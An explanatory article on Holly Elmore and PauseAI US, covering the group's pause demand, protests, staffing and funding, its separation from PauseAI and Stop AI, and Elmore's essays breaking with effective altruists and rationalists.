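# Holly Elmore's essays on PauseAI US: strategy, reception and lessons

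## Holly Elmore, PauseAI US and the essays

Holly Elmore is an evolutionary biologist who founded and directs PauseAI US, a grassroots group that campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems until their makers can show that they are safe. Since 2023 she has written about the campaign as it happened, covering what the group tried, who helped, who refused, and what a movement against a rich industry needs from its members. Most of these essays appeared on Substack and the EA Forum, the main message board of the effective altruism movement. She aimed many of them at people she had once worked with, which explains much of their heated tone.

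Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It focused at first mostly on global poverty and farm animals, and later took up the risk that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The rationalists, a community around the forum LessWrong, were discussing that risk years before the public had heard of it. The two groups overlap heavily, and they provided much of the early money for AI safety and many of the first people to work on it. Some of those people now work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose offices PauseAI US pickets.

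### From Harvard to full-time advocacy

Elmore earned a PhD in evolutionary biology at Harvard, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). She organized for EA there from 2014 to 2020, according to staff biographies in a PauseAI US fundraising post (2024). She then joined Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to EA, to study the welfare of wild animals and whether people could improve it. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an appeal from about the end of 2025, Elmore wrote that she had spent a decade as an EA leader and that pursuing PauseAI had forced her to quit her job.

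An open letter changed Elmore's course. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Until then, most people in AI safety had worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system do what its makers intend, and had treated a halt as politically out of reach. No major laboratory stopped, but the letter introduced the idea to the public and gave people without a technical background something to ask for. In *Holly Elmore*, her profile on the institute's site, she recalls that after the letter she saw a way to contribute "that wasn't being tried".

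Elmore proposed a modest first plan on an early fundraising page, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*. It included letter-writing parties, reminders to call senators, articles and online groups, with demonstrations to follow once there were enough people. She expected to discover the right methods as she went.

Polls encouraged her. Surveys in the months after the letter found more Americans in favour of a pause than against one, and PauseAI US now describes its members as belonging to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI". In a comment under the appeal of about the end of 2025, Elmore wrote that 70 to 80 percent of the public like the position if someone explains it to them. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and few of the people who agree contact a politician. A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian branch, commenting on LessWrong beneath *Existential AI safety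 needs an effective social movement*, described a first meeting with a politician's staffer who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, even though surveys showed wide concern in Australia. Elmore's project rests on the belief that organizers can get concerned people to contact their politicians.

### What the pause would be

PauseAI US calls for an indefinite pause, whereas the 2023 letter asked for six months. Lucido Data's *PauseAI US* gives the organization's stated purpose in its tax filings as a "global pause on frontier AI development", lasting until people can be confident that the technology is safe for humanity. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose systems, so the demand applies to training new and more powerful models and leaves existing ones in use. The international organization, PauseAI Global, says explicitly that it is not asking for AI development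 to stop permanently.

The group wants an international treaty because if only one country or company halted, the others could continue. In the 2024 thread, Felix De Simone, who lobbies Congress for PauseAI US, described how he explains this to congressional staff. He tells them that an AI system that escapes human control would be a "doomsday device" that ruins everyone, including the country that built it, so the United States gains nothing by building it before China. He cites the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons as precedent. He suggests enforcing a treaty by tracking the specialized chips that AI training needs, detecting large training runs, and building reporting mechanisms into the chips themselves.

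The brief statements of the demand do not specify who would certify that a system is safe, or by what test. Elmore's profile adds a second condition, that "representative oversight" be in place before development resumes. The international organization gives the fullest description of the end state. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by Da Rui and Fournes, describes a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it.

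PauseAI US backs federal and state safeguards as well as the treaty. It has said since 2024 that most of its good effects will probably come from moving the Overton window, the range of positions that the public and politicians treat as acceptable. The reasoning is that if a pause becomes thinkable, milder rules start to look moderate. People can support PauseAI US without fearing extinction. Elmore described the membership in 2024 as a coalition that included artists angry about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA worried about digital copies of themselves, climate activists and opponents of deepfakes, though she and most of the leadership put extinction first. This breadth makes it easier to recruit but harder to say what the membership as a whole has signed up for, beyond the word "pause".

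### One name, two organizations

Strangers regularly take PauseAI US for the American office of PauseAI. The two are separate, though the confusion is easy to forgive.

PauseAI predates PauseAI US. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded the organization in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It has been a registered non-profit foundation since February 2024. By early 2026, Maxime Fournes was chief executive and Meindertsma chaired the board. PauseAI is a federation of national chapters, and its website listed Elmore among the chapter heads.

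PauseAI is the name of the whole movement, but PauseAI US is "a separate legal entity", Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. Writing as PauseAI US on the funding platform Manifund, she told a prospective donor that the main reason for the separation was that American law restricts how nonprofits may lobby, and a group that lobbies Congress has to follow those rules closely. Ideally, she wrote, the international body would incubate national organizations, which would then run their own programs.

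She also thought PauseAI US was better run than PauseAI. In 2024, PauseAI had no full-time employees, and Meindertsma was also running a for-profit company. He wanted to pay volunteers small stipends, while Elmore wanted to hire staff to direct volunteers in protests and lobbying. She granted that PauseAI had the better website and the larger online community, but thought its digital focus worked against the local, in-person groups that both organizations said they wanted. Elmore admitted her bias, and the comparison is dated because PauseAI has since added a chief executive and a management team.

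By 2026 PauseAI and PauseAI US were keeping their distance from each other. Da Rui and Fournes opened their appeal for PauseAI with a note that PauseAI US has "a different leadership team and approach", and that year PauseAI withdrew its support from PauseAI US's current leadership. Several readers found the note inadequate. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that because the names are so similar, each group's actions reflect on the other regardless of their legal status. Another, who reported being a target of Elmore's public attacks, argued that the two groups had been closely linked at the start despite their formal independence, and that PauseAI should disclose this when fundraising. Both points seem fair. Legal separation determines who controls the budget and who answers to the tax authorities, but it has little effect on how a congressional aide or journalist understands the name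 "PauseAI".

A third group, Stop AI, adds to the confusion. Elmore told Goldman that she expelled its two founders from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, which PauseAI US rules out.

### Staff, activities and money

In November 2024, PauseAI US had three employees: Elmore, De Simone in Washington, and Lee Green, whom it had just hired to run operations. It still had three about a year later.

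In 2024 PauseAI US described its work as protest and lobbying. It planned a protest every quarter, leafleting and a social event every month, and letter-writing workshops timed to particular bills. De Simone had spoken to 16 congressional offices since August and found that many had never heard of the idea that people might lose control of AI. PauseAI US now lists three programs: media, volunteer-led local groups, and training for volunteers who lobby their own representatives. It counts more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails to them.

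These are the group's own figures, and they measure effort rather than whether any lawmaker changed position. The count of calls is also rough. When PauseAI US raised money for better software, it explained that callers had to fill in an online form after each call, so many calls went unrecorded.

PauseAI US has been short of money, though less so than before. It took in $288,000 in 2024 and spent $249,000, according to Lucido Data. Late that year it received nothing in the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that the investor Jaan Tallinn finances, and announced that it had enough money to operate only until the end of December. Salaries were its largest cost at $260,000 a year, with about $24,000 for operations and at most $15,000 for events. The emergency appeal on Manifund raised $100,000, including $90,000 from one donor who gave a single bitcoin. Soon afterwards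 the group obtained 501(c)(3) charitable status and began to collect donations in its own name.

By about the end of 2025 Elmore projected a yearly budget of $440,000, in line with the year before, and set a target of $1 million for 2026, partly to build a reserve and partly to hire a fourth person. She denied that the group was struggling, and named among its supporters the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, whose letter had led her to this work. Open Philanthropy, the largest grantmaker aligned with EA, was not one of them, and Elmore resented the reasons it had given her. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a recommended grant of $200,000, nearly half of the projected budget. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes the grant as support for raising public awareness.

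Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending at under $600,000 over three years in more than 15 countries. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote in November that grassroots groups had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates once founded such a group and is sympathetic to them, but PauseAI's low spending supports the claim.

### The essays

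Elmore's writing on the campaign falls into three phases.

- 2023. "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public", which argues for taking the issue to ordinary voters, appeared on the EA Forum in September. In October came "The International PauseAI Protest", which Elmore wrote with Joseph Miller and Meindertsma and which the EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page still lists. Both are patient pieces by someone who expects to persuade fellow members.
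- 2024 and 2025. In November 2024 Elmore held a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum and asked its readers to vote for PauseAI US in their annual donation election. She criticized EA there for dropping causes that turn out to be hard, but still as one of its own. By *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, about the end of 2025, she no longer counted herself a member. Among Elmore's forum comments from around the same time or soon after are links to shorter and angrier follow-ups, one of them "You can just leave EA". By her own description, readers had voted them "down to hell".
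- June to September 2026. Elmore set out to publish a Substack post every day in June and managed nine between the 21st and the 30th. They include "Fuck The Epistemics" (23 June), "Decoupling is wrong" (25 June), "Scouts need soldiers for their work to be worth anything" (26 June), and "On callouts" in two parts (27 and 29 June), on condemning people by name for siding with AI companies. A third part, on 1 July, pointed readers to her appearance on the interview show Doom Debates. "You can't have courage for someone else" followed on 26 August, and on 5 September a recorded conversation with Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. That was still the newest entry on 20 September.

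Elmore's lessons from PauseAI US are scattered through essays, replies to hostile commenters, and interviews such as Shapira's Doom Debates episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She has never written a single account of what the group attempted, what worked and what she would do differently. She drew these lessons while leading the campaign, and several of the texts end with an appeal for money. A campaign leader sees things that no outsider can, such as which arguments hold a volunteer's attention or how a congressional office reacts to the word "extinction". Elmore also has a strong incentive to believe that her strategy is working and that those who refused to join had bad motives.

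## Does public protest work? Elmore's lessons on tactics

Elmore argued for protest in September 2023, in "The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public". She had barely begun organizing protests, so the essay is mostly a forecast, which her later experience partly tests.

### The argument of 2023

Elmore first argued from history that public advocacy can work. The novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Frederick Douglass's speeches and John Brown's uprisings strengthened American opposition to slavery. The National Woman's Party pressed President Wilson and the legislatures into supporting votes for women. Temperance campaigners won Prohibition, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving helped raise the drinking age to 21. She conceded that causes are hard to prove in such cases and that the changes were not always desirable. She concluded that advocacy was worth trying even if it works only some of the time,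 because the stakes are so high and so few people were campaigning in public about AI risk. Her examples cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because they include only campaigns that won. They also include methods she would later forbid her own volunteers to use, since John Brown killed people and the suffragists broke the law.

Elmore next argued that the public would listen. In the week after the March 2023 open letter, YouGov polls found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults favoured a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 percent. By August, 76 percent said they worried about extinction from AI, and 82 percent wanted developers to go slowly. One commenter objected that Americans are unusually gloomy about AI, which matters for a policy that has to be global. Elmore replied that the United States would lead on policy, and that the international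 survey in question covered current products, not future dangers.

She took the third step from animal advocacy, where she had worked. An inside game seeks change through access to companies and officials, and an outside game seeks it through public pressure. The Humane League, an animal charity, negotiates welfare pledges with food companies and also holds protests. More radical activists might break into a farm at night and film the animals. A company that fears a break-in has more reason to sign a pledge. Elmore thought AI safety had developed only the inside game. In her view, this made sense while politicians dismissed the subject as science fiction, but no longer did after ChatGPT. She also thought inside work confused ordinary people, who do not expect someone who thinks a technology might kill everyone to take a job building it.

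Public support would help in three ways. Politicians with worried constituents can stand up to an industry lobby. Researchers who test models for dangerous abilities would depend less on the companies' goodwill. Regulation would also slow AI development, and although people usually complain about such delays, here they are the aim. Elmore's example was the environmental review that American law requires before some construction projects, which takes a federal agency 3.4 years on average.

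As a slogan, "Pause AI" is short and hard to misread, whereas "Align AI" needs a long explanation and "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything. It also shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show that a new model is safe. At present, everyone else has to show that it is dangerous. When critics complained that the demand lacked detail, Elmore answered that advocates supply the purpose of a law and legislators write the text. She took one technical objection more seriously than the others: algorithms would keep improving during a pause on large training runs, so the first big run afterwards might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. But she thought that demand for chips would fall during a pause, and that regulators could let computing power rise in controlled steps.

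### Lessons from the first protests

Elmore's first protest, in 2023, brought 25 people to Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose the company's open release of its language models. It drew more interest from reporters than she could easily handle. Her second, that autumn, was one of seven around the world before the British government's AI Safety Summit. She was better prepared for the press this time, but it showed less interest. In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she guessed that a company makes a clearer opponent than a summit on another continent, and that many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta. She therefore chose OpenAI for her next protest.

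She also wanted protests to be simpler. Her earlier ones had come with extensive documentation tailored to each event, and she had concluded that people should be able to turn up with just a homemade sign and the view that the company leads in AI and AI should be paused. PauseAI US calls this constant demand for a pause the "big ask". Events usually also have a "small ask", a topical demand that gives reporters something new to write about. Elmore told The Inside View that small asks felt "very performative", since the company would refuse anyway, and that only the general idea of pausing had ever brought her recruits or press attention. The OpenAI protest still had a small ask, which caused most of the trouble that followed.

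### OpenAI, February 2024

Elmore had planned a general protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office for 12 February 2024. In January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later *Time* reported that OpenAI was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Ending that relationship became the protest's small ask.

Elmore's press release said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which states the company's mission. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, which sets rules for customers of its public services. Elmore explained the mistake in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts that she began on the EA Forum in 2022. She had quoted the charter while drafting, then started using the word for both documents, in speech and in writing, until she half believed the more serious claim herself. Volunteer proofreaders missed the error because the sentences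 read well. When she found it, she corrected the text, added a note admitting the error, told the protesters' group chat and spent hours tracing copies. She was still handling media work alone, and she resolved that her first employee would check all public statements, because someone who knew the subject well would catch errors that a proofreader could not.

Mikhail Samin, who had built a website arguing for a moratorium on AI and who attended the protest, accepted in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024) that the charter error was honest, but he objected to Elmore's corrected announcement. It still said that OpenAI had dropped a rule against military uses and then taken a military client, and it concluded that a company which revises its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience cannot be trusted. It did not mention that the known work consisted of open-source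 cybersecurity tools and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, or that the policy still prohibited weapons development. The old policy had also never bound OpenAI, which could always have signed a separate contract with the Pentagon. The next day, Samin spoke to three protesters who were surprised to learn all this. He would have had no complaint if Elmore had gone back to the general message, and he asked the EA community to create "mechanisms" against misleading statements by people acting alone.

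Elmore rejected the last point outright. PauseAI US "is not an EA org", she wrote, and does not need EA approval for its program. In the comments under Samin's post, she conceded that she had not expected readers to assume that weapons work was involved, and that she should have removed the language accusing OpenAI of hypocrisy. She said that in her hurry to fix one word, she never reconsidered the rest. She still defended the demand, arguing that cybersecurity work could give the military a foot in the door.

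Samin was right about the announcement, which left out that OpenAI's Pentagon work was supposed to be cybersecurity. A caller had told Elmore this during the Inside View interview, before the protest. The press coverage suggests that the omission mattered. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* quoted the event description, wrote of the "militarization of AI" and didn't mention cybersecurity, although The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* did. But "deceptive" implies intent, as another commenter pointed out to Samin, and haste explains the evidence just as well. Elmore was also entitled to say that her organization does not answer to EA, but that only determines who may discipline her, not whether the flyer would have misled a stranger.

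A commenter who helps run LessWrong raised a different problem with small asks. Someone who turns up to support a pause also adds to the crowd behind the organizers' other demands that day, and might not agree with those demands.

Elmore's worry about the foot in the door looks better founded now than it did in 2024. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of Defense in 2026, and Local News Matters reported another picket outside OpenAI's headquarters that year. Futurism's *Open Season* reports that the company gave its limits as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". The 2024 flyer was still inaccurate at the time.

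### Staying within the law

Elmore believes that disruption can work. She told The Inside View that the animal rights group PETA shifts people's views even while they complain about its stunts. But PauseAI was among the first protest groups in its field, and she wanted it to keep its conduct "unimpeachable" and leave stunts to some other organization.

Stop AI soon took up that role. Its co-founder Sam Kirchner had helped organize the February 2024 protest as head of a group called No AGI. Elmore says she expelled him and Guido Reichstadter. According to a PauseAI US statement quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the two founded Stop AI because the leadership refused to let them chain themselves to OpenAI's doors and block the exits.

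The founders' account is less about discipline. Morgan (2026) writes in *Inside the AI resistance*, a profile based partly on a hike with Reichstadter, that the two men met through Pause AI and bonded over civil resistance, which Pause AI did not allow. Morgan mentions no expulsion. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview outside Anthropic's offices, Reichstadter said the groups differ in their goals, since Stop AI holds that nobody should ever build superintelligence, whereas Pause AI would allow it once it can be done safely. The accounts are compatible. VentureBeat had already noted the same disagreement about goals between No AGI and Pause AI at the joint protest.

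Stop AI also had its own theory of how protest works. Remmelt (2024) argued in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that a small group could keep causing trouble for OpenAI by peacefully blocking its entrance again and again. Elmore's approach needs large numbers of people who will call a politician, and many of them would stay away from a group whose members get arrested.

Her rule did not stop the public from associating the two groups. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its offices after reports of threats by a man linked to Stop AI. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reporters found that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's international chat server. According to PauseAI, none called explicitly for violence. Elmore told Goldman that the server was separate from her group's organizing channels. PauseAI US could also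 point to the pledge of nonviolence and lawful conduct that its volunteers sign. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both groups, replied that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people without any call to violence. The pledge does not address this objection, which concerns the group's message rather than its volunteers' conduct. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of protest groups.

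Elmore's tone has hardened, though she stays within the law. In 2023 she told a worried commenter that friendly tactics should come first and that she hoped never to need hostile ones. At a 2026 training event she recommended "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", which by then included criticizing individuals by name.

### Many fears, one demand

Elmore calls breadth the great strength of the pause position. An illustrator who fears for her income and a researcher who fears extinction can ask for the same thing without either having to persuade the other first. Elmore often leaves extinction out when she talks to strangers. She told The Inside View that it is enough that companies are making something very powerful that they do not know how to control.

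One critic on the EA Forum thought the coalition's breadth would backfire. Opponents of AI want many different policies, the critic argued, so together they could spend their effort on image generators and copyright, which have little to do with extinction, or push for rules that concentrate power in the biggest companies. Elmore guards against this by making a single demand, which works only to the extent that supporters know what they have joined. At the same 2026 event, a local organizer described running a petition table where passers-by asked "pro or anti?" and signed at once on hearing "anti-AI" or "pro-human". Signatures collected this way show dislike of AI but may not show support for a treaty on frontier training. PauseAI supporters commenting on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (November 2025), by contrast, objected that they are not anti-AI.

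Elmore also worried about party politics. Her nightmare in 2023 was that Donald Trump would say "Pause AI" and everyone who disliked him would turn against the idea overnight. She thought only a coalition too varied to belong to one side could prevent that. After the 2024 election she described PauseAI US as "avowedly bipartisan" and said its next steps would be the same under any government. In June 2026 she wrote about the left's attitude to AI in a post titled "The problem is not that leftists don't 'believe' in AI", whose subtitle named the problem as culture war.

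She also came to insist that partial success counts. Around the end of 2025, she complained that EAs treat PauseAI as a last, desperate attempt when it is "a strategy that works at all doses". She had already accepted partial success in early 2024, when she said she would be very happy with a compromise that merely slowed development, such as licences for AI hardware. The claim follows from the Overton window argument, and it makes the strategy difficult to refute, because any new safety rule can count as a partial success. It also assumes that small doses help, which people who fear polarization deny.

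### Turnout, Congress and the polls

The most common objection is that the protests are small. VentureBeat reported "dozens" of protesters at OpenAI in 2024. Nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), but a separate campaign called Stop the AI Race led that march, and PauseAI members were only some of the marchers. Elmore answers that EAs stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the idea. That may well be true of some EAs, but it cannot explain why so few of the other Americans who tell pollsters they want a pause came either.

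The EA Forum critic who distrusted the coalition also accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it, and compared it to an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. The critic's example was a blockade, a tactic that Stop AI uses and Elmore does not. The point about consensus is stronger, because experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, even though prominent scientists and the heads of the leading laboratories have said that it could. Elmore would say that such disagreement is itself a reason to make developers prove their systems are safe first. Her historical examples do not help her much here, because abolition and women's suffrage were moral causes that did not depend on a forecast about a technology.

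The fullest outside description of the group's work comes from a participant in PauseCon, the conference that PauseAI US ran in Washington in 2026. The participant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also wants a halt, and so was inclined to approve, but online arguments had led them to expect worse. Organizers came from as far away as Idaho and Alaska. De Simone arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty people. Volunteers first asked for a treaty and for public statements about extinction risk, then offered a more moderate option, a bill on AI risk evaluation from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Staffers asked good questions, though the participant admitted that it is their job to be polite. The protest at the Capitol drew little notice from passers-by, in a city that sees many protests, and mainly affected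 the people taking part. PauseAI US then had about 30 local chapters and was aiming for 75 by the end of the year. It now lists more than 50.

Protest seems to help recruit and keep volunteers, who then lobby. It is harder to say whether the lobbying works. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but said she could not act without public support, which Elmore wants to build. The closest American example comes from PauseCon, where a local organizer described following up with his representative's office for weeks until it gave its support. The participant who reported this does not record what the office agreed to do.

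Public opinion in late 2026 favors the campaign. In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including majorities in both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. Opinion on that question had not polarized along party lines, a danger that worried Elmore's readers in 2023. Transformer's November analysis of the midterm elections, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and strong legislation had become much more likely. Transformer is not neutral, since its publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which also funds PauseAI US. PauseAI US cannot have been one of the winning campaign groups, because American law bars charities of its type from campaigning for candidates.

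PauseAI US can't take credit for the public's worry about AI either. Most Americans in YouGov's poll already favoured a pause in the week after the 2023 letter, before Elmore had organized any protests. Because the 2026 question was about speed rather than a pause, the two figures don't show that opinion changed. Elmore told The Inside View in early 2024 that the public's good sense "isn't even really something we did", and said ChatGPT was probably responsible. Evidence of her group's own contribution would have to come from what legislators do after their constituents visit.

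## Why Elmore broke with effective altruists and rationalists

Elmore published her 2023 case for protest on the EA Forum because she counted its readers as allies. By about the end of 2025, she had told them that she was no longer one of them and would stop trying to change their minds. She says she broke with them because AI companies have captured the community, so people who fear the technology end up helping to build it or keeping quiet about those who do.

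### The capture argument

Elmore now objects to working at AI companies, but in 2016 she thought it made sense to place safety-minded people at OpenAI, which was still small enough for them to shape its standards. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* and the comments beneath it, Elmore (2025) dates the change to the release of ChatGPT. By then the companies had a method that worked, a valuable product and rivals to beat. She argues that over the next two years OpenAI proved its safety teams were expendable, and Anthropic kept building bigger models regardless of what its safety researchers were doing. In her view, one new hire will not change the course of a company with a thousand people and investors to satisfy, and the company is far more likely to change the hire.

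Elmore thinks the larger harm is that people who could be calling for regulation stay silent. Some employees of AI companies have signed non-disclosure agreements. People outside the companies also hold back, because they hope for a job there, need to cooperate with the staff, or trust friends who work there.

In *You can just leave EA*, one of her angry follow-up posts, Elmore says grants have a similar effect. She recalls that early members did their own research and compared notes. Around 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs much of the movement's shared infrastructure, began to focus on recruiting "core EAs" into a handful of careers. Since then, she says, a small group has decided what counts as effective, because it controls the money and the teaching materials. Her example is her old employer, Rethink Priorities, whose main client was Open Philanthropy. She says the funder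 dictated what to research and whether staff could share it, and that wanting to please it affected how clearly she could think. This is some of her best evidence, since she is admitting a weakness of her own, but it concerns a research group's dependence on a funder, not anyone's dependence on an AI company.

Elmore wrote in a forum comment that insiders, once captured, "rationalize together". On Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she called the usual rationalization the "Anthropic defense", which is that someone less careful, or China, would build the technology anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so employees can describe it in whatever way justifies the job.

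Elmore thinks demands for rigor also let people outside the AI companies avoid the question of whether a pause is right. She wrote in her donation appeal that if her critics can make her look incompetent, they can stop asking themselves that question. She also saw a double standard in how the same critics give credit for small advances in technical safety but not for a pause campaign's partial successes.

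In June 2025 Elmore described all this as a "serious courage problem". She said she objected to the fear she saw in EAs at the thought of opposing AI companies or losing their standing, not to their having a different theory of change. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with the gist and said he had struggled with the problem himself when he worked at OpenAI. He wrote that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who think they are immune. Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with the companies when doing so improves safety, reported that policy professionals were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction or a pause. Kokotajlo's testimony is good evidence that the pressure exists, but he left OpenAI and now speaks freely about it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim "You will be corrupted".

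### The case for working inside

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtime EA researcher, replied to the April 2025 post, saying that the claim that corruption is inevitable did not match his impression of the people he knew. He suspected that people seeking jobs in AI policy face more pressure to keep quiet than people who deal with AI companies, and Kran's remark about policy professionals fits that. He also thought that a company job can give someone expertise and an audience. For example, he thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less impact if an unaffiliated group had written it. Another commenter added that insiders can do well-funded safety research, warn governments, and help steer a company at a critical moment, but did not claim that these benefits always outweigh the drawbacks.

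A third, Jason, took the capture argument seriously without endorsing it. He suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. He suggested that people who take the job anyway live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them quit.

Jason also asked what would happen if EAs left the companies en masse. Elmore answered that almost nothing would change there, but that the safety movement would become clearer and stand more of a chance. So her case depends mostly on what people would do after they left, and by her account someone who quits and then says nothing in public has achieved little. Her answer is also hard to reconcile with her charge that these employees are helping to bring about a catastrophe. A commenter tried to reconcile the two by suggesting that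 the employees contribute nothing to safety but still help the company make money, but in that case their leaving should reduce the company's income.

A disagreement about whether alignment or coordination is easier underlies the argument about motives. Elmore believes that "alignment is not tractable and coordination is", and points to the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Cotton-Barratt replied that pausing AI would be harder than any of those, because AI has enormous commercial value as well as military uses. He thought a pause would become much more likely after some larger shift, such as a near-consensus among scientists or public alarm at how AI was changing ordinary life.

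A commenter on the donation appeal argued more generally that reasonable people will disagree widely, and that there is no need to suspect their motives, because it is so uncertain how well a pause movement would work, how much safety research is possible inside the companies, and how likely disaster is. Elmore replied that these look like simple parameters only to someone who already takes EA's assumptions for granted. She may be right that a salary or a friendship biases people's estimates, but a motive to be wrong doesn't prove that someone is wrong, and finding out requires checking the estimates themselves.

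### Shulman and the timing of a pause

In reply to the "courage" post, a commenter called Denkenberger guessed that most EAs and rationalists would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk, and cited Carl Shulman, a researcher influential in both communities. Elmore said people were misreading Shulman. She wrote that he had recently messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses would be bad, and PauseAI does not advocate those.

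Denkenberger then quoted Shulman at length. Shulman had said that a willingness to pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the chance of a later one. He might think differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, which he thought "much more suitable". He ranked an early pause well below alignment research and government supervision of the companies as something to ask of politicians.

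If AI systems eventually make AI research ten times faster, a six-month halt at that point would hold back as much progress as a five-year halt today. By this reasoning, a society that will tolerate only one halt should save it until then.

Both of them have a point about the quotation. Shulman left room for the kind of pause that PauseAI US wants, so Elmore is right that he cannot be cited against it. But his doubts went beyond unilateral pauses. He also thought that advocates had better uses for their political capital.

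Elmore argued that "to get a pause at any time you have to start asking now", and that waiting for the last possible minute was fragile. In the same comment she told Denkenberger that he was really looking for permission to stay on a "corrupt" path, although he had not yet given his own view on a pause. Denkenberger replied that he was uncertain about the best course. As a compromise, he suggested building the movement and drafting the laws now, but calling for a pause that begins when AI crosses some threshold. Elmore rejected this, arguing that nobody can reliably time a political demand and that people warm to an idea as it becomes familiar. This is a sensible answer to the fear that asking too early will wear out the public, but Shulman's main worry was about using up the pause itself. A forum staff member asked Elmore to step back from the thread, while praising some of her posts as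 among the best on the site. She replied that the forum was no longer a safe space for her and that she would stop commenting.

### Scouts, soldiers and decoupling

Elmore's quarrel with the rationalists came to a head over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, and Nate Soares argue for stopping the development of superintelligence. PauseAI US held launch events for the book in about four American cities. At an online launch party, Elmore recorded the interview that became Doom Debates' *These Effective Altruists Betrayed Me* (2025), where she said that AI safety insiders care more about their reputation in tech circles than about lowering the risk. She later told Shapira that she had expected LessWrong to celebrate the book, but its readers seemed more excited by critiques of it written in their own style.

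According to Shapira, the LessWrong team answered that the site exists to surface new information, that its readers already knew what Yudkowsky thought, and that promoting a book was not its job. That is a reasonable policy for a discussion site, but Shapira regretted that no other community existed to promote the book. It became a bestseller anyway, and Elmore believes it persuaded Senator Bernie Sanders, so the rationalists' lack of enthusiasm seems to have done it little harm.

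In June 2026, in four Substack posts on consecutive days, Elmore moved from criticizing the rationalists' behavior to criticizing their method. "Epistemics" is the community's word for habits of reasoning and judging evidence. In the subtitle of "Fuck The Epistemics", she calls "good epistemics" a dog whistle for "coming from the right background and sharing our frame". In other words, she thinks people use the phrase to decide whom they need to listen to.

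In the next day's post, Elmore complained of people so preoccupied with what *would* happen that they did nothing about what *should* happen. Its subtitle compares them to a wizard betting on a tournament. Rationalists are fond of forecasting and customarily ask people for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe. When Shapira asked for hers, Elmore gave 50 to 60 percent but said she does not really think that way, since the risk is already intolerable. She also criticized people who hedge between a pause and a future run by AI companies. She thinks hedging comforts them about a future they cannot control and stops them from trying to change it.

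"Decoupling is wrong" criticizes judging a claim apart from who is making it and what will follow if people believe it. The subtitle, "Depending on the context", is a joke about decouplers ignoring context. Elmore's remarks elsewhere help explain her objection. She thinks readers should not admire an essay that carefully lists the reasons against joining an AI company, even if it is well argued, if the writer then takes the job.

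The fourth post draws on the distinction between scouts and soldiers that the writer Julia Galef popularized. A scout tries to find out what is true, even when it is unwelcome, while a soldier defends a position. Rationalists generally aspire to be scouts. Elmore answered that even the most accurate map "is worth nothing without soldiers to do something with it".

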